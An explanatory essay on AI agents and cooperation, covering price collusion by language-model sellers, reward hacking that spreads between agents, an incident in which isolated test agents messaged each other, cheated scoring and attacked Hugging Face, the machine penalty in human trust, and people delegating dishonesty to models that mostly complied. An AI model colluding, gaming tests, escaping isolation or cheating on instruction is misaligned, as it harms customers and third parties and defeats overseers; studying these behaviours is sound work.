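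Agents that can communicate privately can reach explicit agreements. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment that placed three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. By the third round, the agents had agreed on minimum prices. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

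Agents do not always keep prices high, and how their owners set them up can make a large difference. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where collusion is harder because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs ended up near the competitive price. Language models kept prices high if they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every period. When they instead worked from summaries and updated their pricing plan only every 25 periods, competition pushed prices down.

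Collusion can also take forms other than high prices for the same product. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models specialised in different products and divided up the markets without communicating directly. It also cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so shoppers were vulnerable through their own agents even though no parties had agreed on anything.

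### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work as a team can harm the people they work for even without planning to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code that got around the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

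Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which contained the code each teammate had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that the check would accept any code that passed the tests.

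An accepted cheat may act as permission or show other agents how to cheat, and both seem to play a part. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the cheating code was the same. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents limited the spread to 12%. In smaller teams, however, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the automatic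 check had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

The cheating did not always last or affect every model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments also covered only one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They still show a difficulty for anyone who wants agents to cooperate, because the shared file that spread the cheating also lets agents on a team build on each other's work.

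### Agents that gave up their own task

Sellers collude because each of them profits, but in July 2026 some agents helped a group at their own expense. OpenAI was testing how well agents could break into software. It had given each agent its own task and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had impossible tasks and began working together to find ways to cheat the automatic scoring. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for information about the scoring.

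METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances or end their run, because the results would help the others. One agent hesitated because it had most of its budget left. After others urged it to go ahead, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

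That agent, like several other volunteers, believed it had already lost its chance to pass, so it was giving up less than it might seem. Among 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, an AI classifier identified interest in the scoring system as a motive in 97 and a wish to help other agents in 21. METR did not check these classifications in detail. It noticed no agents leaving the shared work to others while they pursued their own tasks. In a public goods game, this lack of free-riding would count as exemplary cooperation, but here it harmed an outside company, and many of the agents had acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was not part of their task.

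Nobody yet knows why the agents made these sacrifices. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Developers train models to be agreeable, so the agents may have given in to pressure. They may have picked up patterns of solidarity from human writing, or learned the behaviour from training that rewarded a group for its joint results. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, favours the last explanation. If that explanation is right, training agents to be good teammates could lead them to serve the team at the expense of others.

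### Law, diversity and better goals

One reply is that societies already know how to deal with harmful cooperation. Competition law forbids price-fixing, and a firm cannot escape it by using software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The law works best when there is an agreement to find, such as the one on minimum prices in Anthropic's experiment. As Calvano and colleagues note, it typically does not cover sellers that keep prices high without an agreement. Agents may also coordinate in ways the people monitoring them cannot detect.

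Regulators could instead change the conditions under which agents set prices. Banning instructions to collude would achieve little, since Fish and colleagues gave their agents no such instructions. Bichler and colleagues advise auditors to examine the model, its instructions and how the firm uses it, including what information the agent receives and how it chooses prices. In their experiments, agents that worked from summaries competed with each other. But firms have little reason to use summaries if another arrangement earns them more, so a regulator or the sellers' platform might have to require them.

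Another reply is that real agents will be too different to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier studies usually paired identical or nearly identical agents. It finds that prices are harder to keep high when one seller is less patient than the other. Suppose one of the two shops in the example gives next week's profit only a fifth of the weight it gives this week's. A price cut then gains it $10 now and leads to later losses that it values at only $6 today, so it lowers its price.

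But differences between agents do not always prevent collusion. Calvano and colleagues found collusion even when the sellers had different costs. In some of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other regularly undercut it, but both prices stayed above cost. Agents may also be less diverse than their owners expect. When Anthropic asked 30 agents based on the same model to build a game, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their working copy of the code.

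A third group of defenders blames the goals that people give agents rather than the ability to cooperate. This is plausible for the sellers, whose instructions put profit first and did not mention customers. It is less plausible for the agents that cheated in Vaid's experiments, because their instructions forbade it. Their training may have given them a stronger tendency to do whatever passes the tests, and Claude's different behaviour suggests that a model with the same shared file can still refuse to cheat. The argument is therefore stronger for goals that come from training than for those in a user's instructions. It is weakest when the goal is legitimate, because a firm may lawfully seek profit, and two agents that each do so separately can still arrive at high prices.

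### A test for harmful cooperation

One way to tell useful cooperation from collusion is to ask who loses by it and whether they would consent. In the donation game, the losses fall on the players themselves, and both would agree to give if they could rely on each other. When the two shops raise their prices, customers have to pay more, and they would not consent to that. The test also explains why self-sacrifice does not make cooperation good. The agents in the OpenAI incident may have accepted losses of their own, but Hugging Face had not agreed to the harm it suffered.

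In judging consent, it makes more sense to ask whether people would accept a general rule that allows a kind of cooperation than whether everyone affected approves of each result. Suppose two small delivery firms share their vans and use the savings to lower their prices. Customers benefit, but a third firm loses business and would object. If its objection were decisive, almost no useful cooperation would pass the test. Yet the third firm has some reason to accept a rule that lets competitors cut their costs, because it could do the same and also buys from other firms that do. Customers have no similar reason to accept a rule that lets sellers fix prices.

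The same question applies to people whom a group excludes. Shirado and Christakis's link-breaking bots reduced the earnings of players who gave nothing, but the bots applied the same rule to everyone and raised cooperation. Most players might well have agreed to that rule before the game, without knowing who would drop whom.

In practice, somebody has to answer on behalf of people who are absent. The cooperating agents are poor candidates because they or their owners benefit. Those who pay may not notice the harm. Each purchase from the two shops costs only $1 more, which is too little for most customers to investigate, but customers together lose at least three times what the shops gain.

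## Do people cooperate with machines they know to be machines?

Helpful agents can do little good if people will not deal with them. If people avoid or exploit partners they know to be machines, developers who want their agents to increase cooperation may have to choose between being honest that the agents are machines and making them effective. The drop in cooperation when people believe their partner is a machine is called the machine penalty. If it is deep-seated, disclosure (telling people that a partner is an AI) will keep reducing cooperation however well agents behave. If it comes mostly from unfamiliarity, it should fade as people learn which agents they can rely on.

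On average, people treat artificial partners less favourably than human ones, and this penalty is well established. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 162 studies that compared how people treat the two in matched situations. People behaved less generously towards artificial partners and saw them as less competent and less likeable. But an average over so many different situations doesn't show what causes the penalty or how long it lasts.

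### Bots that did better in disguise

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of what people are told about a partner from the effect of how the partner behaves. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, about half with another person and half with a bot. The researchers told some participants in each half the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

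People cooperated with bots 46% of the time and with humans 41% of the time. But people who thought their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whatever the partner really was. The bots therefore did better than humans only when they passed as human. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but by the second and third, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made the same choices.

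The gap lasted for all 50 rounds. Talal Rahwan, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the team had hoped people would get past their distrust once they saw how the bot played: "Sadly, we failed at this goal." Before the game, the team told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved much like those who did not get this advice.

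The algorithm, S++, may have helped sustain the penalty. It maintains a target for the payoff it should get from its partner, and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as that target falls. Disclosed bots met more defection, so their targets fell further. People who distrusted the bot were therefore playing against a machine that was adapting to their distrust.

### Mistrust or exploitation?

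People who refuse to cooperate with a machine may be acting out of fear or greed, as in any social dilemma. Better information about machines should make them more willing to cooperate if they fear that the machine won't, but it could make them less willing if they expect the machine to cooperate and want to exploit it.

The evidence that people exploit cooperative machines comes mainly from a group of researchers in Munich. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, Jurgis Karpus and others, 2021) reported nine experiments. Participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans, but were less willing to cooperate in return. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 604 Americans from the earlier research with 600 people in Japan.

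Some of them played a trust game in which the first player could stop at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chose between 70 points each and a selfish split of 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. Others played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same position. The table gives the share of people who cooperated:

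| | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, second player in the trust game** | 75% | 34% |
| **Japan, second player in the trust game** | 66% | 56% |
| **United States, prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% |
| **Japan, prisoner's dilemma** | 41% | 42% |

Second players in the trust game already know that their partner has trusted them, so they cannot be acting out of fear. American first players were also about as willing to trust an AI (78%) as a human (74%), but American second players did not behave in a trustworthy way towards AIs. Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan. People in Japan felt much the same about exploiting a machine as about exploiting a human.

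Karpus and colleagues conclude that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan, but their data support only the claim that it is weaker there. The ten-point drop among Japanese second players was not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reason for the difference between the countries is unclear. A common explanation is that Buddhist and animist traditions, in which objects can have souls, make people in Japan more considerate towards machines, but a review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and Korea see robots less positively than people in Western countries do. Both sets of data predate ChatGPT.

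Keeping money from a machine may not be a failure to cooperate at all. If the partner has no use for money, a single gift in the donation game costs the giver 1 and helps nobody. This may explain the Americans' lack of guilt. The penalty is more troubling if the machine is playing on behalf of a person.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decisions for a participant, who then received the resulting payoff. The rest tried to tell the AI's decisions from those of humans. Players were less cooperative towards the AI than towards humans in every game. For example, 62% trusted the AI with their money and 74% trusted a human, and in the prisoner's dilemma 49% cooperated with the AI and 56% with a human.

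Mistrust must be part of the explanation, because the gap also appeared in games where players could gain nothing by exploiting their partner. In the stag hunt, two players who cooperated got 8 units each, while a player who held back got at most 5. Cooperation fell from 76% with humans to 70% with the AI. ChatGPT always cooperated in this game, so everyone who held back with it earned 3 units less than they would have by cooperating. In another game, both players earned more if they named the same planet from a list of five. People chose the most popular planet 69% of the time with a human but 60% with the AI, apparently because they were less sure what the AI would pick.

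Players who did not know whether a human or ChatGPT had made their partner's decision behaved as they did towards humans, even though they expected others to use AI. They seem to have given their partners the benefit of the doubt. People did hand over decisions to ChatGPT slightly more often when they could do so in secret.

Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023. Their participants played each game without learning what their partners had done, so they could not correct mistaken beliefs. The Americans in Karpus's experiments had shown no such mistrust, perhaps because the instructions told them the AI was being developed to care about outcomes much as humans do. People's expectations of a machine may depend heavily on what they have heard about it.

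### Worse terms for players labelled AI

In group bargaining, people can leave a machine out of a deal or include it on worse terms. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured both effects with 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle the division by holding to it for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start and steadily lost value, so everyone had a reason to agree quickly.

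The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but people made all the decisions, and none of them knew how they were labelled. Because the experimenters assigned the labels regardless of how anyone played, any difference in earnings between the labels must come from how players responded to them.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence a round and those labelled Human earned 87.9 pence, a gap of about 18%. The gap began with the opening offers, when players facing one opponent of each kind offered the human about 3.3 points and the supposed AI about 2.5. Even players who were themselves labelled AI offered less to opponents with that label.

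Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the earnings gap to worse terms and 29% to exclusion from agreements. Players labelled AI took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for those labelled Human. When included, they received 87.3 pence, compared with 99.6 pence for players labelled Human. If they had taken part as often on the same poor terms, they would still have earned only about 77 pence a round. The gap was present even in agreements that all three players accepted. In earlier experiments with the same kind of bargaining, women earned less than men mostly because others left them out. A company or regulator that checks only whether agents are included in agreements would miss most of the disadvantage found here.

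The experimenters told some participants that the AI players were independent agents, and told others that the AI players might be acting for people who had delegated their decisions. If people bargain hard with machines because nobody is harmed, the second description should have reduced the gap. The gap was 16.0 pence when the AIs were described as independent and 14.8 pence when they were described as possible delegates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A formal test narrowly failed to rule out an important difference, so a modest effect remains possible. But there is little evidence that calling an AI a delegate protects the person it acts for.

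The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players had the Human label as when two had the AI label. It did not clearly change over the ten rounds. But the players labelled AI were ordinary people, so their opponents had no unusual fairness or reliability to discover. A real agent might bargain better than its owner and so make up for the worse treatment. The participants were all Americans recruited online, and about 9% later said they had doubted that the AI players were AI. If anything, these doubts probably made the measured gap smaller.

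### When people can choose their partner

People treat machines differently when they can gain by choosing a reliable one. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 975 people played a trust game in which candidates competed to be chosen. A "selector" with 10 points could keep them or entrust them to one of two candidates. Entrusted points tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates one question and read their answers. In mixed groups, five of the ten candidates were people and five were bots based on GPT-4o, and the pairings changed every round.

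The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. When selectors weren't told which candidates were bots, they still chose bots and humans about equally often. They could have identified most of the bots by their answers, which were more than twice as long as the humans'. Choosing the longer answer would have picked a bot 95% of the time when one was available. Instead, selectors attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' meanness to bots, so they expected 1.4 points too much from humans and 5.4 too little from bots. They made the most profitable choice in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% for selectors in all-human groups.

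In a second experiment, icons showed which candidates were bots. In the first two rounds, selectors chose bots 36% of the time and humans 53% of the time, although they expected at least as much back from the bots. They seem at first to have preferred humans for reasons other than money. They learned as they played, and in the second half of the game they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. The human candidates then returned less than before, rather than more, which made up for being chosen less often, at least in the short run.

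Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 rounds instead of 10 and got the same reversal. With more time, bots also overtook humans when their identity was hidden, but in that condition selectors increasingly kept their points rather than trust anyone. Selectors with the most mistaken beliefs about the candidates were the most likely to do this. Disclosure therefore hurt the bots at first but later helped both them and the selectors, while human candidates earned less in the second half.

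The bots won because they were more generous, as models trained to be agreeable tend to be. A company could instead build an agent that returns as little as people will tolerate. People would then learn to avoid it through disclosure and experience, which is also useful.

### Fairness, norms and conversation

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether generosity is enough to overcome the machine penalty, in which case the most generous agents should get the most cooperation. In their experiment, 1,152 people played a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round. Players exchanged messages before each choice and knew whether their partners were humans or machines. The researchers gave each language-model agent one of three characters. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner, selfish agents looked after only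 themselves, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on their own.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other humans. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents and also with the cooperative ones, which always kept their promises. Many people agreed with a cooperative agent that both would cooperate, and then defected.

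Psychologists distinguish warmth, roughly whether someone's aims fit with one's own, from competence, the ability to achieve those aims. Yasseri and colleagues report that both affect which artificial partners people prefer and whether they stay with them, in addition to the partners' performance. But in Wang's experiment, people took advantage of the cooperative agents even though they rated them as more likeable and trustworthy than humans. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to choose an agent as a partner without stopping them from exploiting it.

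Cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke their promises, as the fair agents did. The three characters also differed in how they reasoned and what they wrote, so this doesn't show that agents should lie. People's expectations are a better clue, because the strongest predictor of whether people cooperated was how much they thought other participants were cooperating. With the fair agents, people expected more cooperation from each other than they did in the all-human games. With the cooperative agents, their expectations were split, as if there was no agreed rule about whether people may exploit a machine that always gives.

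Kinga Makovi and colleagues also pointed to shared norms in 2023, finding that trust in mixed groups of humans and machines depends on whether people believe that others agree on cooperating. In PsyPost's *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives*, Makovi called the experiment a "stylized society" and cautioned that people may act differently towards bots elsewhere. In later work by the same group, letting players punish each other raised cooperation with machines, but people still cooperated less with machines than with humans. The gap closed only when players could both punish and reward each other.

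Conversation can increase people's cooperation with a machine they interact with repeatedly. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without communication, and in 84% if they could chat once at the start of each game. Also chatting before every later round added less than one percentage point. With the same opportunities to chat, people cooperated about eight percentage points less often with a human partner than with the AI, though this difference was not statistically reliable by the last three games.

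A single conversation was probably enough because the AI was predictable. It nearly always began by cooperating, and then mostly played tit-for-tat. Cooperating with such a partner also pays. Mutual cooperation earned 30 points a round and mutual defection 17, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 37. If defection ends cooperation for good, it fails to pay when

30/(1 − w) > 37 + 17w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 0.35,

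where w is the chance of another round. This is close to the one-third threshold in the donation game, and the actual chance was far above it. The unanswered question is how large the penalty was before people could talk, because Anwar and Georgalos did not test pairs of humans without chat.

People do not always learn accurately from experience with machines. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors*, a 2023 prisoner's dilemma study, found that about 60% to 80% of participants cooperated with a partner that kept its promises, whether it was a human or an AI. But in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) found that people in a repeated trust game could be too forgiving of an AI. Participants trusted human and AI partners about equally at first, but then invested more in the AI and were more willing to keep investing after it let them down than after a human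 did, which an agent could exploit.

### When the label makes no difference

The penalty may also disappear because nobody can see what the machine does. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot. Each player had 100 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally among the four. They told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human. After each round, players saw only the group's total contribution.

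The label made no detectable difference. The average contributions of the two sets of groups were equivalent to within five tokens, a margin the researchers had not set in advance. The label also made no clear difference when participants then played a single prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group. People mainly adjusted their contributions to what the group had given before.

Whether the bot contributed everything, nothing or the group's previous average also made no significant difference. If people hardly noticed a free-rider, we can't infer much from their indifference to its label about how they would treat a machine whose behaviour they could see. They also couldn't withhold money from the bot alone, because each token in the pot returned 0.375 to every player. Anyone who gave less to deprive the AI would also have hurt two other people. Even so, many real groups work like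 this, and Mutzner and colleagues provide good evidence that adding an AI member need not spoil cooperation in them.

### What would explain the different results?

Repetition explains some of the differences. Most of the penalties appear in single games, where people have only their expectations to guide them. Over repeated rounds, they can learn that an agent is better than they expected. But repetition alone does not always remove the penalty, which lasted for 50 rounds in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues and for ten in the bargaining game.

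Experience helps only if people can tell which partner was responsible for what happened. Selectors who could see the labels learned that bots returned more, while those who could not attributed some of the bots' returns to humans. In the public goods game, players saw only the total, so they could not confirm or correct their views about machines.

Whether this knowledge leads people to cooperate with a machine depends on whether they gain by it. A selector who learns that bots are generous earns more by choosing them. Someone who learns that a machine always gives in the donation game earns more by exploiting it, but cooperating with a machine that plays tit-for-tat earns more if the two are likely to meet again. In the bargaining game, every point for the AI was a point less for somebody else, so knowing the AI better gave people no reason to offer it more.

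How people treat a machine may also depend on who receives its earnings. Godazgar and colleagues cite two bargaining studies which suggest that people treat an AI better when they understand that a human benefits. This cannot fully explain the penalty, which remained in Dvorak's experiment even though ChatGPT's decisions affected real people's earnings.

The 2019 experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Its bots reciprocated, people could see every move, and both sides could gain by cooperating, yet the penalty lasted. Possible reasons include the bots' inability to talk, their declining targets, and the lack of a human partner in the same game for comparison. Attitudes may also have changed since then. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these explains it.

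### May a machine pass as a human?

If disclosure reduces cooperation, one could argue that people should let machines hide what they are. The deception did not obviously harm the people deceived in the 2019 experiment, since those who cooperated more with the bots also tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hidden bots to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, where the jury agrees not to know who is playing because this leads to better choices.

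They also point out where the comparison with blind auditions fails. Such auditions make hiring fairer as well as more efficient, but nobody owes a machine fair treatment in the same way, and deceiving people may fail to respect their dignity. A bot also can't ask each person for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy of being deceived in certain situations.

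They probably would not have good reason to agree. A rule that lets helpful agents hide that they are machines would also help harmful ones. In the romance-scam experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people trusted a hidden AI partner more than a human operator, and more of them did what the AI asked. Concealment can harm people even when the bots are generous. Jiang's selectors made worse choices because they could not tell whom to credit, and some eventually stopped trusting anyone.

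The case for disclosure is therefore strongest where people deal with agents repeatedly and can learn from the results. It is weaker for a single encounter, where disclosure has an immediate disadvantage and no later benefit for the two parties. Even there, honest labels help people form accurate beliefs about agents in general, which they can use in their next encounter. The European Union's AI Act already requires disclosure in many cases. Dvorak and colleagues argue that disclosure should be combined with measures that give people grounds for trust, such as rigorous independent testing. An agent with a good test record would lose less by disclosing that it is a machine.

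### An experiment that could settle the matter

A better test would change one thing at a time. People could play the repeated donation game over several weeks, with many partners and an 80% chance of meeting each partner again. All partners would play tit-for-tat, but some would be software and others people who had agreed to follow that rule, so the experimenters could label every partner truthfully.

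The experimenters would then vary whether participants see the labels, whether they see each partner's choices or only an average, and whether a machine's earnings go to a real person or to nobody. If people cooperate less with machines because they think no one is harmed, the penalty should shrink when a person receives the money. If the reason is that they don't know what to expect, it should shrink when they can follow each partner's choices, regardless of who gets paid. If the penalty remained after both changes, that would suggest a more basic reluctance to treat machines as partners. Running the experiment in Japan and the United States, with current models, would show whether the results differ between the two countries.

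The groups with hidden machines should also keep playing after the experimenters reveal the truth. In existing studies, the deception usually lasts until the game is over, so they measure how much concealment increases cooperation but not how much discovery reduces it. Concealment could reduce cooperation overall if people who had unknowingly played with machines then cooperated less, with both humans and machines, than people who had known from the start.

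## Does acting through an AI agent make people more generous or less honest?

Delegation means having an agent make or carry out a decision on one's behalf. People who delegate usually have to decide beforehand what the agent should do in a range of situations. This could make them fairer, because they aren't yet annoyed with a particular partner or tempted by a particular gain. But delegating also puts some distance between people and the act, so someone who would be ashamed to tell a lie may feel less ashamed of setting a goal that the agent can reach only by lying.

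Experiments have found both effects. People acting through AI agents have mostly become more cooperative when tempted to leave the effort to others, and less honest when tempted to misreport something for money.

### Programming a car before the journey

*Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (2019), by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, reported five experiments with 1,225 volunteers in all. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, their simulated car stopped with the air conditioning either on for comfort or off to save energy. Half of them decided at each stop. The other half programmed their car in advance, and they were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off, whether or not they described themselves as selfish.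 These cars did what their owners had chosen, unlike the automatic steering in Shirado's driving experiment, which followed the same rule for everybody.

The result surprised the researchers, who had expected more selfishness because of earlier work on human intermediaries, Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*. They think the immediate reward for a selfish choice is less noticeable to someone writing a program than to someone sitting in a hot car. A second experiment supported this. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that people also cooperated more when they could reprogram their cars during the game, so the effect did not depend on locking them into their first decision.

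People may not need a machine to get the fairness benefit of acting through one. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by de Melo in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through machines. People who had no machine to program, but had to state before the game what they would do in every possible situation, also behaved more fairly. The benefit in that study seems to have come from planning ahead.

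### Agents in a game of shared risk

Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied delegation in the collective-risk dilemma, a kind of public goods game in which a group tries to avoid a loss. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses what they have left.

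A player who gives 2 every round contributes a fair share of 20 and keeps 20. Suppose the other five have each done this, so the account holds 100. The sixth player keeps 20 by giving 20, but can expect only 0.1 × 40 = 4 by giving nothing. If the others give 120 between them, the sixth player can give nothing and keep 40. If they give less than 80, the group will fall short of 120 even if the sixth player gives all 40 units. Players therefore have a reason to wait to see what others do, but if they wait too long, the group can no longer reach 120.

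In one version, people chose one of five agents to play for them. Three gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4), one gave only if the others had given enough in the previous round, and one gave only if they had not given more than enough. The agents had letters instead of names, so no label told people which was the generous one. In another version, people set an agent's first contribution and how it should respond to what the others gave. The table shows how many groups reached the target:

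| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Agents that people chose | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Agents that people customised | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the agents acted as commitment devices. People playing for themselves often began with a fair contribution and then gave less, perhaps because they feared that others would let them down, whereas an agent kept to its plan. About 41% of the customised agents gave more when the rest of the group gave less, which helps a group that has fallen behind. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a later experiment in which people could revise their agent's program. They still aimed for the target and seemed less discouraged by a bad first round than people playing without agents.

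However, the comparison covers only 12 human groups and 23 groups of agents. If delegation made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in five. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) reports that most players were university students and that the pandemic prevented further sessions with customised agents. But only five of ten human groups had succeeded when other researchers ran the same game, which makes a real improvement more plausible.

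Delegation also made earnings more unequal. Suppose four people choose the agent that always gives 2, one chooses the agent that always gives 4, and one chooses the agent that gives nothing. The group contributes 12 units a round and reaches exactly 120, but the most generous player ends with nothing, the free-rider ends with 40, and the others have 20 each. Someone playing for themselves could have noticed this and contributed less, but these agents followed fixed rules. This may be one reason most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had customised their agent were more willing to use one again.

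### Delegating a lie

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied whether people would have an agent cheat for them. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. Many of the experiments were based on the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty in which a participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns that many cents. In these experiments, everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported a six every time earned 60.

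In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways:

- **Rules.** The participant stated which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Training data.** The participant chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. In one set the reports were honest, in another they were sometimes too high, and in the third they were always six.
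- **A goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In the second experiment, 801 people took part, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did. The results for these people closely matched those of the first experiment:

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
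| Gave the machine rules | about 75% |
| Chose its training data | about 50% |
| Set its goal | 12–16% |

Köbis and colleagues expected honesty to fall when people chose training data or a goal, because both let people obtain a lie without spelling it out. Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, since someone who tells a machine to report a six when the die shows a one can't plausibly deny asking for a lie.

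The figure for goals needs careful interpretation because the experimenters counted every position on the dial except "maximize accuracy" as cheating. Someone who set the dial at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or about 14%, which is within the range they found. Some people may also have chosen a middle position as a compromise without thinking of it as a lie. Each step along the dial was worth only about 4 cents on average.

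But random choices cannot explain the whole result. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated in this way did so as much as possible. That is at least a quarter of everyone who set a goal, about twice as many as chance would produce. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

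### Who refuses to cheat?

Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language, as they would another person. In a third set of experiments, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model. They asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, about the same share as with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

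AI agents followed dishonest instructions more often than human agents did. The human agents were another 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the writer wanted. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, these people complied in 42% of cases and GPT-4 in 93%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the fully dishonest requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The human agents and GPT-4 both followed more than 96% of the honest instructions.

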